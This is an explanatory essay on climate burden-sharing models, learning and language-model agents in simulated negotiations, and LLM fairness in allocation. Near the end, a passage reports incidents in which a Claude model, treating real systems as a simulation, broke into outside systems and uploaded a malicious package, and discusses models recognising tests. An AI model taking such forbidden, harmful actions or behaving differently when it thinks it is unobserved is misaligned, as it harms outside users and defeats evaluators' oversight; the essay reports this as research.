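A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of emissions, and firms cut emissions until the next tonne would cost them more than the charge. The price in a region therefore equals the cost of the last tonne it cuts. A planner that weights everyone equally, but can't move money, will share out the cuts so that the last tonne costs the same amount of utility in each region. With logarithmic utility this means

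$$\frac{\tau_A}{c_A}=\frac{\tau_C}{c_C}$$

where $\tau$ is the carbon price. A's price should be 25 times C's, because A's people are 25 times as rich. Under Negishi weights the incomes cancel and the two prices are equal.

Lang reran RICE with each kind of weight and with two discount rates for the welfare of future people. The table gives the best carbon price for 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne.

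| Weights | Discount rate on welfare | US price | Africa price | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi | 1.5% | 25 | 25 | 3.00 |
| Equal, one world price | 1.5% | 29 | 29 | 2.93 |
| Equal, regional prices | 1.5% | 338 | 5 | 2.60 |
| Negishi | 0.1% | about 100 | about 100 | 1.84 |
| Equal, one world price | 0.1% | 121 | 121 | 1.73 |
| Equal, regional prices | 0.1% | over 410 | 23 | 1.59 |

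In the third row, the American price is about 68 times the African one. The Negishi weight of an American in this model is roughly 70 times that of an African, so the two ratios are the same apart from rounding. The ratio could have been calculated from the income figures and the value of $\eta$ without running RICE. The critics are therefore right that the model's settings decide in advance how steeply the effort should rise with income.

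Their case is weaker on how much the world as a whole should cut. Lang shows with a simple two-region model that equal weights can raise or lower a single world price. If the poor region loses half as large a share of its income to warming as the rich one, equal weights lower the best price by 17%, and if it loses twice as large a share, they raise it by 16%. Both figures assume logarithmic utility and similar costs of cutting emissions. A modeller who chooses equal weights out of sympathy for the poor may not know in advance whether they will raise or lower the price.

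In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (2021), Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues ran RICE with equal weights, first with a single global carbon price and then with regional prices. Under the single price, the three poorest regions were worse off for decades than they would have been with no near-term carbon price. Under regional prices, all three were better off than with no carbon price. The broad pattern held when the team changed the damage estimates and when they replaced RICE with another model, FUND.

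Equal weights are also a value judgement. Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that such weights ignore who caused the problem, except insofar as past emitters tend to be rich today. Equal weights also lead to startling advice. In Lang's run at the 0.1% rate, the five richest regions stop emitting carbon dioxide from industry in 2025.

In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) treat the weights as an assignment of initial rights. At one extreme, countries have a right to pollute, and those who would suffer must pay them to stop. At the other, everyone has a right to an unpolluted atmosphere, and polluters must pay for abatement and damage. Each arrangement has its own set of weights, and Negishi's weights imply a mixture of the two. There are therefore several ways to separate climate policy from the problem of global inequality, and each makes different countries pay, which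 undercuts the idea that the weights simply keep the two apart.

Models with learning agents do not need Negishi weights, because each region maximises its own score. But the question of how to weight regions returns when someone adds up the scores. In the 2025 version of JUSTICE, the agents' shared reward depends partly on the sum of regional output in dollars. This sum implicitly counts a dollar the same in every region, as Negishi weights do.

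The choice between shared and private rewards matters at least as much. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained agents in a small model whose equations lead in the long run to either a green future with unlimited growth or a stagnant one that runs on fossil fuels. Agents with the same goal reached the green future in over 90% of test runs, while agents with opposing rewards rarely did. The team says it "arbitrarily assumed" the learning algorithm and parameters behind each agent.

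### Discounting the future

Emission cuts cost money now and prevent damage decades later, so a model has to compare dollars across time. A standard way to value a dollar that arrives in $t$ years is

$$\frac{1}{(1+\rho)^t}\left(\frac{c_0}{c_t}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_t$ are incomes now and then, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the model discounts people's welfare merely because they live later. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. With $\eta$ at 1.5, a dollar then counts for about a twentieth of a dollar now, even if $\rho$ is zero. Adding a $\rho$ of 1.5%, the rate associated with Nordhaus, reduces $100 of damage in a century to $1.16 today. With the 0.1% that Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review for the British government, it is $4.64.

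Stanton accuses the users of Negishi weights of inconsistency, because their models count a dollar for less when it goes to a richer generation but not when it goes to a richer country. In the example, a dollar for people in the next century counts for one-twentieth as much as a dollar for people today, because they will be seven times as rich. A dollar for the people of A counts as much as a dollar for the people of C, although the people of A are 25 times as rich.

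Economists who favour a higher $\rho$ often infer it from interest rates and savings, which reflect how people actually trade present against future consumption. Critics reply that people's impatience about their own lives is little evidence of what they owe later generations. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) treats the discount rate as a normative question about equity between generations, and adds that measuring welfare by discounted world output ignores how that output is distributed among people alive now.

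In Lang's table, the discount rate affects peak warming more than the weights do. Lowering the discount rate under Negishi weights reduces peak warming from 3.00°C to 1.84°C, while switching from Negishi to equal weights with regional prices reduces it only to 2.60°C. The weights have more influence on who cuts emissions, so a reader who checks only the discount rate, the setting economists argue about most, would miss the choice that matters more to a poor country's delegation.

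Modellers can also choose the rate to fit the answer. Budolfson and colleagues say they set theirs at 0.8% because it produced a peak of 2°C, so that peak is not evidence that 2°C is the best target. Their subject was how the cuts divide between regions, and they report that other rates hardly change this.

In reinforcement learning this judgement can look like a technical detail, because every agent has a discount factor and a programmer may well choose one that makes training stable. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a reward a century away counts for 37% of its value. At 0.95 it counts for 0.6%, and the agent has almost no reason to prevent damage that far off.

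### Damage and climate

The damage function, which converts warming into lost output, looks more like a matter of fact. RICE gives each region its own curve, and Africa's is particularly steep. When Lang gave Africa the same curve for temperature damage as the United States, equal weights with a single world price led to 3.00°C of warming instead of 2.93°C, the same as under Negishi weights. Removing Africa from the welfare total had the same effect. So the case for a higher world price depended on both a moral premise, that Africans count equally, and an empirical one, that warming will hurt them more.

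The curve also contains value judgements. Someone has to decide whether it includes deaths, lost species or the disappearance of a language, and how many dollars each is worth. A model that measures only lost output will show little damage in places where output was already low.

In an early version of JUSTICE, the effect of the moral setting depended strongly on the scientific one. *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE* (Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues, 2023) tests three principles: maximising total welfare (utilitarian), favouring the worst off (prioritarian) and reducing inequality (egalitarian). It combines each with RICE's own climate equations and then with FAIR, a newer climate model. With RICE's equations, the utilitarian and prioritarian policies kept long-run warming below 2.5°C, while the egalitarian policy led to 12°C. With FAIR, all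 three led to 4°C or more, and the utilitarian policy produced the most warming.

The 12°C result seems more likely to reflect a badly specified objective than a discovery about equality, because an inequality index can improve when everyone becomes equally poor. The reversal is still informative, because a delegation that asked which principle leads to the most warming would have received opposite answers depending on a climate module it had probably never thought about.

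### The starting baseline

A model needs a projection of what each country would emit if it made no effort, and that projection can reward high emitters. In the 2025 version of JUSTICE, an agent chooses a percentage cut from a baseline that continues current trends. If A, B and C each cut their present emissions by 50%, A is left with 5 tonnes per person and C with 1. This is grandfathering, although the equal percentages make their efforts appear equal.

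Projections can make this worse. If the modellers expect C to triple its emissions to 0.6 Gt a year as it develops, a 50% cut leaves it 0.3 Gt. If they expect C to stay poor, the same cut leaves it only 0.1 Gt, so the forecast of poverty limits C's growth. If the projection assumes that A would have adopted no climate policy, A gets credit for cuts it was going to make anyway.

The start date similarly affects the answer. JUSTICE begins in 2015, so countries' earlier emissions appear only as carbon already in the air, which harms everybody, and as capital, which belongs to whoever has it. No agent owes anything for past emissions unless a modeller writes that debt into its reward. This removes past emissions as a criterion for dividing the $100bn bill, the criterion under which A would pay the most.

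### Small states in large regions

The 2025 version of JUSTICE has data for 57 regions but only 12 agents, because more agents would have taken a lot of computation to train and been hard to analyse. Its developers say that studying equity properly may require dividing the world more finely. One agent in such a model may represent dozens of governments that have little in common.

A model that groups people by region can understate the harm a disaster does. For example, an island might have 400,000 people, each with an income of $5,000 a year, in a region of 100 million people whose average income is $10,000. If a storm destroys half the island's income, the loss is $1bn, or 0.1% of the region's income. A model that uses only the regional average would count this as a loss of $10 per person. With logarithmic utility, the islanders' actual loss of welfare is nearly three times what the model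 would calculate. The island also has no party agent of its own, so it can't refuse a deal.

*The Aggregation Dilemma in Climate Change Policy Evaluation* (Schumacher, 2018) measured how grouping regions affects the estimated social cost of carbon. Merging all the regions of RICE-99, a 1999 version of the model, into one lowered the estimate by 40%. Schumacher's extrapolation suggests that a model with every country separate would give an estimate more than eight times that of the one-region version. The 40% figure deserves more trust than the extrapolation because it comes from rerunning the model.

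Modelling each country separately would still hide the poor within it. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (2015), Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues divided each region of RICE into five income groups and found that the best carbon price rises considerably if damage falls mainly on the poorest.

### Who can inspect the settings

Most of the best-known models come from institutes in Europe, the United States and Japan. This affects whose questions they are used to answer and who notices an odd assumption, though it doesn't make the models biased. In a talk on *Climate justice and equity in integrated assessment models*, Kwakkel, one of JUSTICE's developers, argues that the information these models produce doesn't match what decision-makers need. He wants modellers to include a wider range of perspectives.

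Cost is part of the problem, since some models require expensive software licences, as Biswas and colleagues point out. They released JUSTICE as open-source code in Python, a free programming language. They imagine delegations using it during climate talks, with each agent representing a country or coalition and its preferences. They also suggest a simpler interface and studies of what negotiators would find useful. The Stockholm Environment Institute already gives poorer governments free access to its energy-planning software, LEAP.

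Free code solves only part of the problem. A delegate from C who downloads RICE still has to know that Negishi weights exist, find them and understand what changing them would do. Training agents also takes computing power, and a rich country can run thousands of variations and bring the one that suits it best to the talks. To reduce this advantage, a fund could pay for a shared team of modellers to run whatever variations the poorer delegations request. It could also refuse to consider any simulated allocation until other parties have had time to change its settings and rerun it.

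### Negotiators hide their values too

Defenders of simulation can fairly say that human bargaining is no more transparent. A diplomat from A who suggests that everyone cut by the same percentage, "to keep things simple", has also chosen grandfathering, and nobody can rerun the talks with a diplomat who holds a different opinion. A model's weights are at least written down. This comparison favors the model a little too much, because the other negotiators know that the diplomat works for A, while many people expect software to be neutral.

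The better defence is that users can expose value judgements by running a model under many of them. Stanton recommended showing policymakers paired results, with and without Negishi weights, and Budolfson and colleagues would make an equal-weights run a standard check. The method also works outside climate economics. In *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs*, Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) planned a net-zero European electricity system for 2050 under several principles, including polluter pays and ability to pay. The fair distribution of power plants across Europe differed significantly depending on the principle.

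Repeated runs can also show negotiators what they disagree about. In *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) recommend varying moral and factual assumptions separately to see whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or a debate about priorities. If A's share barely changes with the damage function but changes a lot with the weights, another study of damage will not bring A and B closer to agreement.

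Somebody still has to choose which settings to try, even if the results are averaged. The average of A's bills under the four rules in the original example is $40bn. Adding past emissions since 1990 as a fifth rule raises it to about $42bn, because responsibility for the past now counts twice. A would reasonably object to the extra rule.

### Measuring the effect of the settings

Researchers can find out which settings matter most by varying all of them and calculating how much of the variation in the results each explains. Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) did this with JUSTICE in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*. Value choices explained over 50% of the variance in global emissions cuts by 2050. Uncertainty about future economies and populations came next, and uncertainty about the climate's response mattered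 least, although the economic uncertainties became more important towards the end of the century. The principle of justice determined which regions made the cuts, which is consistent with Lang's finding about the weights.

Percentages like these depend on the range of values tested. Suppose a model sets A's bill at $50bn or $54bn under one principle, depending on the damage estimate, and at $30bn or $34bn under another. The choice of principle then accounts for 96% of the variance. If the researchers had picked a second principle closer to the first, with bills of $46bn and $50bn, the choice would account for only half. The test is most convincing when the parties themselves propose the principles, so that the range reflects a real disagreement.

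That analysis also concerns a planner, and simulated bargaining needs a further comparison. Researchers could use a simple formula to predict each country's share from the settings alone, then train the agents many times from different random starting points. If the formula predicts the shares well, the bargaining added little. If it doesn't, the shares might reflect something about negotiation, or they might be due to chance, like the uneven shares of the four identical countries in the model by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues. A delegation would have reason to take the results seriously only if the shares consistently departed from the formula in the same direction across runs, and still did so under the principles its opponents had chosen.

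## Whether simulated agents behave like the governments and people they stand for

Simulated countries can depart from a formula in the same direction on every run and still mislead a delegation. Suppose the simulated country A always agrees to pay $50bn of the $100bn climate bill, and negotiators base an agreement on that figure. If the real government of A walks out of the talks when asked for more than $45bn, the agreement fails even though the simulation gave the same result every time.

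How closely an agent must resemble the party it stands for depends on what the modeller claims. To predict that A will refuse $50bn, the modeller needs an agent that reacts as A does. A claim about a mechanism, such as that fines reduce cheating, requires less resemblance. The simulated countries must cheat for reasons that real countries share, but the simulation can get the size of the effect wrong. Agents used only to suggest possibilities, such as a loophole in a draft treaty, need hardly any resemblance because people can check the suggestions.

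The regions in RICE-N learned from a reward, not from records of what governments did, and climate modellers mostly make claims only about mechanisms. The imitation players in the Democratic AI experiments learned from games played by humans. Language-model agents fall between the two. Their training text is full of people and governments making decisions, so researchers are tempted to treat them as stand-ins for both.

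### The right average from the wrong agents

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares nine language models with people in a large experiment. About 600 players, linked in a network, repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperates, a player earns 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earn nothing from neighbours who defect.

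For the main comparison, the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 4, the model whose average was closest to the human average. The table shows how often players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven number of neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
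| Uneven, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, broadly as it did in the human game. But the agents differed from one another much less than people did in three of the four settings, and they responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. The researchers had picked the model for its average behaviour, so the mismatch in variation is more informative than the match in the overall trend.

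For burden-sharing, the spread in how often individuals cooperate may matter more than the average, because one large country's refusal can make a deal fail. If both distributions on the grid were bell-shaped, about 6% of people would cooperate less than a tenth of the time, but only 0.3% of agents would. A rule that fails when a player rarely cooperates would therefore look much safer in the simulation than it is. When the researchers made a fifth of the agents choose at random, fluctuations on the two fixed networks became more like those among people, though the agents still responded to their neighbours differently.

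*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a comparison with governments. It gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as students at American universities who had played countries and organisations in four crisis exercises. The models chose the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, and by the second round the models did little better than chance, if at all.

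The students' decisions are an imperfect benchmark because the 63 first-round decisions amount to about one student group per role, and a second group might have disagreed with the first quite often. The models agreed with the students most over a wildfire, where the parties mostly wanted the same thing, and least over rivalry in the Arctic. The models justified their choices mainly by stability and coordination, with little adversarial reasoning. A dispute over who pays for climate damage is probably more like the Arctic exercise.

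Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that language models are less likely to reproduce known human effects when an experiment involves several agents. In one experiment, four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and some of them know its quality. If informed buyers are present and no queue has formed, the others should suspect that the product is bad. No model reproduced all the original results, possibly because the others could learn nothing from how the simulated informed buyers behaved. Countries also judge one another by their offers, so a well-simulated country C could draw the wrong conclusion from the offers of a badly simulated country A.

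### Talks that almost never reach agreement

Ordinary bargainers hesitate, concede late and settle for imperfect deals. Andric tested whether language models can imitate this in simulated talks about limits on bank trading and about which customers should lose power in an electricity shortage. In every run, the agents knew that an authority would decide any issue they left unresolved.

| Agents | Runs that ended in agreement |
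|---|---|
| Language models, no notes, reasoning off | 1 of 180 |
| Language models, no notes, reasoning on | 0 of 135 |
| Language models that write structured notes | 141 of 180 |
| Scripted agents that concede as time runs out | 14 of 15 |

The talks failed almost every time with or without "reasoning", an optional mode in which the model works through the problem privately before it answers, so this mode alone does not explain the failures. In one case, reasoning only made the failure harder to notice. DeepSeek V3.2 softened its position in 93% of the electricity runs and took a different path each time, so it would have passed a check of whether the talks looked lively, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-offer on every turn of every run.

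The notes recorded each side's concessions and the issues still open. They had an effect only when the agents wrote them, and a ready-made summary of similar information made no difference. With notes, Gemini and DeepSeek reached agreement in at least 13 of 15 runs in every scenario, a rate Andric also considers implausible. The scenarios were inspired by real talks in which a US agency negotiates a rule with the affected parties, and such talks reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases.

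The scripted agents show that a deal was possible under the same rules, but holding out may still have been sensible, since the agents lost nothing by letting the authority decide. No people played these scenarios, so nobody knows how often humans would have agreed.

The result matters for the dispute over binding allocation because a ministry that tested draft agreements on such agents would see almost all of them end in deadlock, and might conclude that only an arbiter could settle the matter. Changing how the agents take notes would have reversed that conclusion.

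### When an assigned identity outweighs the payoffs

Modellers usually tell a language-model agent whom it represents. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether agents then follow the payoffs or the role. Agents playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each choose between a green action and one that harms the environment for short-term gain. In 41 scenarios, green choices by all four are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for all four to choose the harmful action. One of these describes a trade embargo that makes clean production impossible and polluting production seven times as profitable as usual.

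Agents from all four models almost never reached the harmful equilibrium in those 12 scenarios when the prompt included role descriptions, even if they could see every payoff. Removing the descriptions alone made no difference. When the researchers both removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, two versions of the Qwen model reached the harmful equilibrium 65% to 90% of the time, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

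Without a role, Qwen does not simply follow payoffs. In the 41 green scenarios, the green choice pays, so an agent that follows payoffs should also reach the equilibrium. But removing the roles and showing the payoffs cut the larger Qwen model's success there from 96.1% to 16.6%.

Realism could also explain part of the effect. The outcome counts as the harmful equilibrium only if all four agents choose it, so one activist who campaigns regardless of the payoff is enough to prevent it. Real activists often campaign even when it leaves them worse off, so a payoff table that assumes they won't may be less realistic than the agents' behaviour. The four models are also small by current standards, and each game lasted a single round.

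Even the layout of a role description can affect how an agent behaves. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round game that they were strategic and wanted the highest payoff, presenting the same content as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point. Two modellers who gave country A the same description in different formats could therefore see it cooperate at very different rates.

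### A climate-finance game with four kinds of player

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares several kinds of decision-maker in one climate game. In the game, three companies decide once a decade for a century how much of their capital to spend on slowing climate change. Their spending lowers the risk of disasters that hit all of them and raises a public sustainability score that may attract money from five investors.

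Companies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise their own profit spent little. A central planner trained to maximise the profit of the whole system spent more. Companies played by two language models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, spent the most, which was more than was best for the profit of the whole system.

Poor arithmetic explains some of the excess spending. When the researchers gave the language models a table of costs and benefits, spending fell but stayed above the planner's level. Spending also fell when they removed all mention of climate from the prompt but kept the payoffs the same. Training therefore seems to bias the models towards climate action, which is a serious problem for a simulation meant to show whether countries will pay for it.

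The human players also spent generously, and the paper concludes that language models resemble people more than the trained companies do. But the human evidence comes from three people playing once, with investment decisions that the researchers replayed from a run with language models. The conclusion is plausible, since earlier experiments show that people cooperate more than pure self-interest predicts. However, it is about individuals and may not apply to a finance ministry, which answers to a cabinet and works within a budget.

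When the simulated companies could talk to each other, they spent less. Some proposed that nobody spend anything, since investors would then have no greener company to prefer. The simulation suggests that talking, which is supposed to help cooperation, could also help companies form a cartel against their investors, a possibility a designer might not have considered.

The companies' spending also depended on the assumed investors. The researchers gave ten simulated investors motives taken from a survey of over 2,000 customers of the fund manager Vanguard, 48% of whom saw no reason to invest sustainably. The companies then spent less, and those played by GPT-4.1 spent less than the profit-maximising trained companies. A modeller therefore could not correct for the language models' generosity by subtracting a constant.

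It is still worth testing a draft agreement with both selfish trained agents and generous language models, because an agreement that holds among both depends less on assuming either selfishness or generosity. However, the behaviour of real governments and people may not fall between the two.

### Whether talkative agents belong in a model at all

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that better imitation would not remove the basic difficulty. A model is supposed to leave things out so that people can see what causes what. They illustrate this with a classic model of how a new product spreads, in which the share of the population that adopts it each year is

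$$(p + qF)(1-F)$$

where $F$ is the share that already has it, $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other people. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.15$, 1% of people adopt at the start, and 4.25% adopt in a year that begins with half the population already owning the product. Anyone can change $q$ and see what happens.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents that talk about the product. One conversation has to represent a year of social contact. If the agents chat freely, most of the text is irrelevant. If the modeller makes them stay on topic and decide by a set of criteria, the conversation adds nothing to an ordinary rule. The agents must also keep their assigned characters while changing their minds believably over decades. Afterwards, it is hard to find the cause of the overall pattern in pages of dialogue.

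This is a thought experiment, and better memory and cheaper computing would ease some of the trouble. The mismatch in timescale is harder to fix, because RICE-N advances in five-year steps, and in five years a real government has thousands of conversations and perhaps an election. Zeng and colleagues think language-model agents suit settings where wording matters, roles stay stable and events unfold at the pace of conversation. The last two days of a climate conference fit that description much better than a century of emissions.

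### Elections, ratification and too few treaties

None of the comparisons above includes a parliament that can refuse to ratify a deal or an election that replaces the negotiators. The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice since 2016. Its exposure to warming and its costs of cutting emissions changed far less in those ten years than its policy did. An agent that considered only damage and costs would probably have stayed either in or out the whole time.

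Simulated agreements are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In *TradeWar*, a language-model agent with a simple prompt reached agreement in 75% of negotiations but scored 57.1 out of 100 for economic health. Another agent, which revised its strategy after seeing how its deals had worked out, scored 68.8. In some deals, exporters had promised goods they lacked the capacity to deliver.

The best source of real decisions is the UN Security Council. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 17,430 votes by individual countries on 1,162 draft resolutions from 1994 to 2024. A language model reads a draft, plays a country's representative and votes. This is closer to prediction than any game with students, but it has weaknesses as a test. Most drafts that reach a vote pass, so a program that always voted in favour would usually be right. The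 votes are public, so a model's training text may include them. The example prompt also names the country but not the government in power. Researchers could compare a model's accuracy just before and just after changes of government, which would at least show whether its votes reflect those changes.

There are far fewer climate treaties to test against than 17,430 cases. Kyoto and Paris are the two main attempts at national emission targets or pledges, and coin tosses would correctly guess whether each held together one time in four. Lowering that chance to 3% would take five treaties. Because real cases are scarce, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds games from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. In these games, no party can take back a commitment and, in the version tested, every party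 knows what the others want. The games are useful for comparing bargaining methods, but they cannot show whether an agent behaves like a government.

### Agents that think nothing is real

A language model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test, and sometimes it recognises the particular experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports on more than 40,000 trials of classic psychology experiments and finds that some effects seen in people appear in models only if the prompt names the experiment. In those cases the model is repeating a known result, which is no evidence that it would react as people would to a new treaty.

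At other times, a model detects only that the situation is staged. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways and found signs of test awareness much more often in traditional hand-written evaluations than in simulations of ordinary use. In the simulations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Modellers could therefore reduce the problem by basing scenarios on real documents and requests.

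Designers of these simulations probably can't entirely prevent models from recognising that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that some tasks are recognisable as tests because their stakes are so high that nobody would yet hand them to a model. Dividing a $100bn climate bill is one of those tasks.

The opposite mistake can do more damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

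Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that run one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. It usually explained such signs as features of an elaborate simulation.

The model's belief that the setting was fake doesn't fully explain what it did. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model mentioned in 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from about 11% without those signs, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two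 newer models did so in just under a third. In every one of those runs, the model had described the setting, or the people in it, as fake. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replicas were in fact simulations.

In an allocation sandbox, a party agent that thinks the money is imaginary may give more away, or cheat more readily, than it would with a real budget. A planner prepared only in a sandbox may keep treating applicants as part of an exercise after a fund starts using its decisions. These risks apply to language models, but not to the planner that Koster and colleagues trained, which receives only a few numbers about the pool and the players and has no concept of a simulation.

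### Evidence for each degree of reliance

Ye and colleagues propose checking simulations least strictly for exploratory work, more strictly for claims about mechanisms, and most strictly for claims about policy. These checks are for robustness, meaning whether a result survives reasonable changes to the set-up. Relying on a simulation for an allocation also requires evidence that its agents resemble the real parties.

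When simulations are used to explore possible outcomes, it should be enough to repeat the runs with other random starting points, other wordings and at least one other model, and then have a person check the results. The cartel that the simulated companies formed is worth a regulator's attention even if real companies would form one less often.

Recommending a rule on the basis of a simulation requires comparing the agents with people. Human groups, preferably including former negotiators, should play the same game. The agents should match the humans' average behaviour, how widely they differ and how often they refuse. An expert's impression that the agents are realistic is not enough, although *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found 14 papers that relied on the judgement of people or of other language models. The ranking of the rules should also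 hold across prompts. If rule X beats rule Y when the role descriptions are in prose but loses when they are in a table, the simulation does not support choosing either rule over the other.

Before its output could take effect, a simulation would need a record of correct forecasts about the same institution, including after changes of government. The forecasts should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming every delegation will repeat its last position. A fund would also need to start with a small, capped sum and return to human decisions if the forecasts began to fail. None of the tests described here comes close to meeting this standard.

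Researchers could start building such a record without giving a simulation any power. Before the loss and damage fund's board meets on 15–18 December, a team could seal its agents' forecasts of which members will support the "starter package" and what changes they will demand. After the meeting, the team could publish the forecasts beside what the members did. One meeting would provide little evidence, but the board meets several times a year, far more often than governments sign a climate treaty.

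## Whether language models allocate fairly and consistently

A planner agent has to divide things by a defensible standard and reach the same division when someone describes the same case in different words, though it does not have to behave like any government. When a planner is trained on a numerical reward, that reward sets its standard, but a language model asked for a fair division has to supply its own, as the tax planner of Wang and colleagues did. Researchers can find out what standard a model supplies only by testing it.

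### Equal satisfaction and freedom from envy

A division is equitable if everyone is equally satisfied with their share, each judging by their own tastes. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. When two people split a sum of money in half, the division is both. The two standards can conflict when people value things differently, as in an example from Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*:

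| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

(The names are added here.) If Ann takes the third good and Ben the first, the division is equitable because each values their own good at 35. But Ann would rather have Ben's good, which she values at 45. If Ann takes the first good and Ben the second, neither envies the other, but the division is not equitable because Ann values her good at 45 and Ben values his at 40.

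Both divisions leave one good unused, and every way of handing out all three makes somebody envious. Giving Ann the first and third goods and Ben the second produces the largest total value, 120. Ann's bundle is worth 80 to her and Ben's is worth 40 to him, but Ben envies Ann because he values her bundle at 60. A climate fund faces similar choices when it hands out things it cannot split, such as a team of engineers or a place in this year's funding round.

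### What models do when asked to be fair

Hosseini and Khanna put ten problems to four language models 100 times each and asked for the fairest division. The problems came from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which people divided a few goods, and sometimes a little money, among a few recipients. The table shows how often the models' answers met each of three standards, though an answer can meet several or none.

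| | Least possible inequality | Envy-free | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 36.2% |

The models differ from people most in how rarely they choose an equal division (first column). In one problem, one possible division gives each of the three recipients exactly 45. About a third of the people proposed it, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 runs and the other models never did. Llama's most common answer, in 69 runs, gave the recipients 48, 20 and 97. The researchers then changed two of the problems to make every other division much more unequal, and the models still did not choose the equal one.

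The models made equally little use of money. In another problem, the natural division of three goods leaves the recipients with 45, 40 and 45, and there are 5 units of money to hand out. Giving the money to the second recipient makes everyone equal, and 55% of the people found this solution, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models. Climate agreements often depend on side payments of this kind.

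Part of the trouble was calculation. The models' explanations show that they tended to give goods one at a time to whoever valued each one highly, which rarely ends in equality, and that they sometimes compared numbers wrongly. When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of four or five finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. Calculation can't explain how differently GPT-4o and Gemini chose from a menu of only unequal divisions, with gaps of 20 to 72 between the best-off and worst-off recipients. GPT-4o took the smallest gap in 89 runs out of 100, and Gemini took the largest in 93.

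Asking for fairness changed the models' choices. When the prompt instead asked for the "most desirable" division, one "acceptable by all" or "an allocation", all four models tended to pick the largest total. Assigning a persona had less effect. GPT-4o produced the equal division in about 17% of runs when told that it cared about equality, and the other models did so far less often. Stating equality as an explicit objective worked no better overall. But when Claude's persona cared about total welfare, Claude produced the largest total at least 99% of the time.

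Details with no bearing on fairness also changed the models' answers. Requiring the answer in a fixed computer-readable format changed the most common division in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. In one problem, Gemini gave the same answer in 99 of 100 runs with that format, but gave that answer in only 7 after the researchers reordered the list of goods. A fund that tested Gemini by repeating one prompt would have missed this effect.

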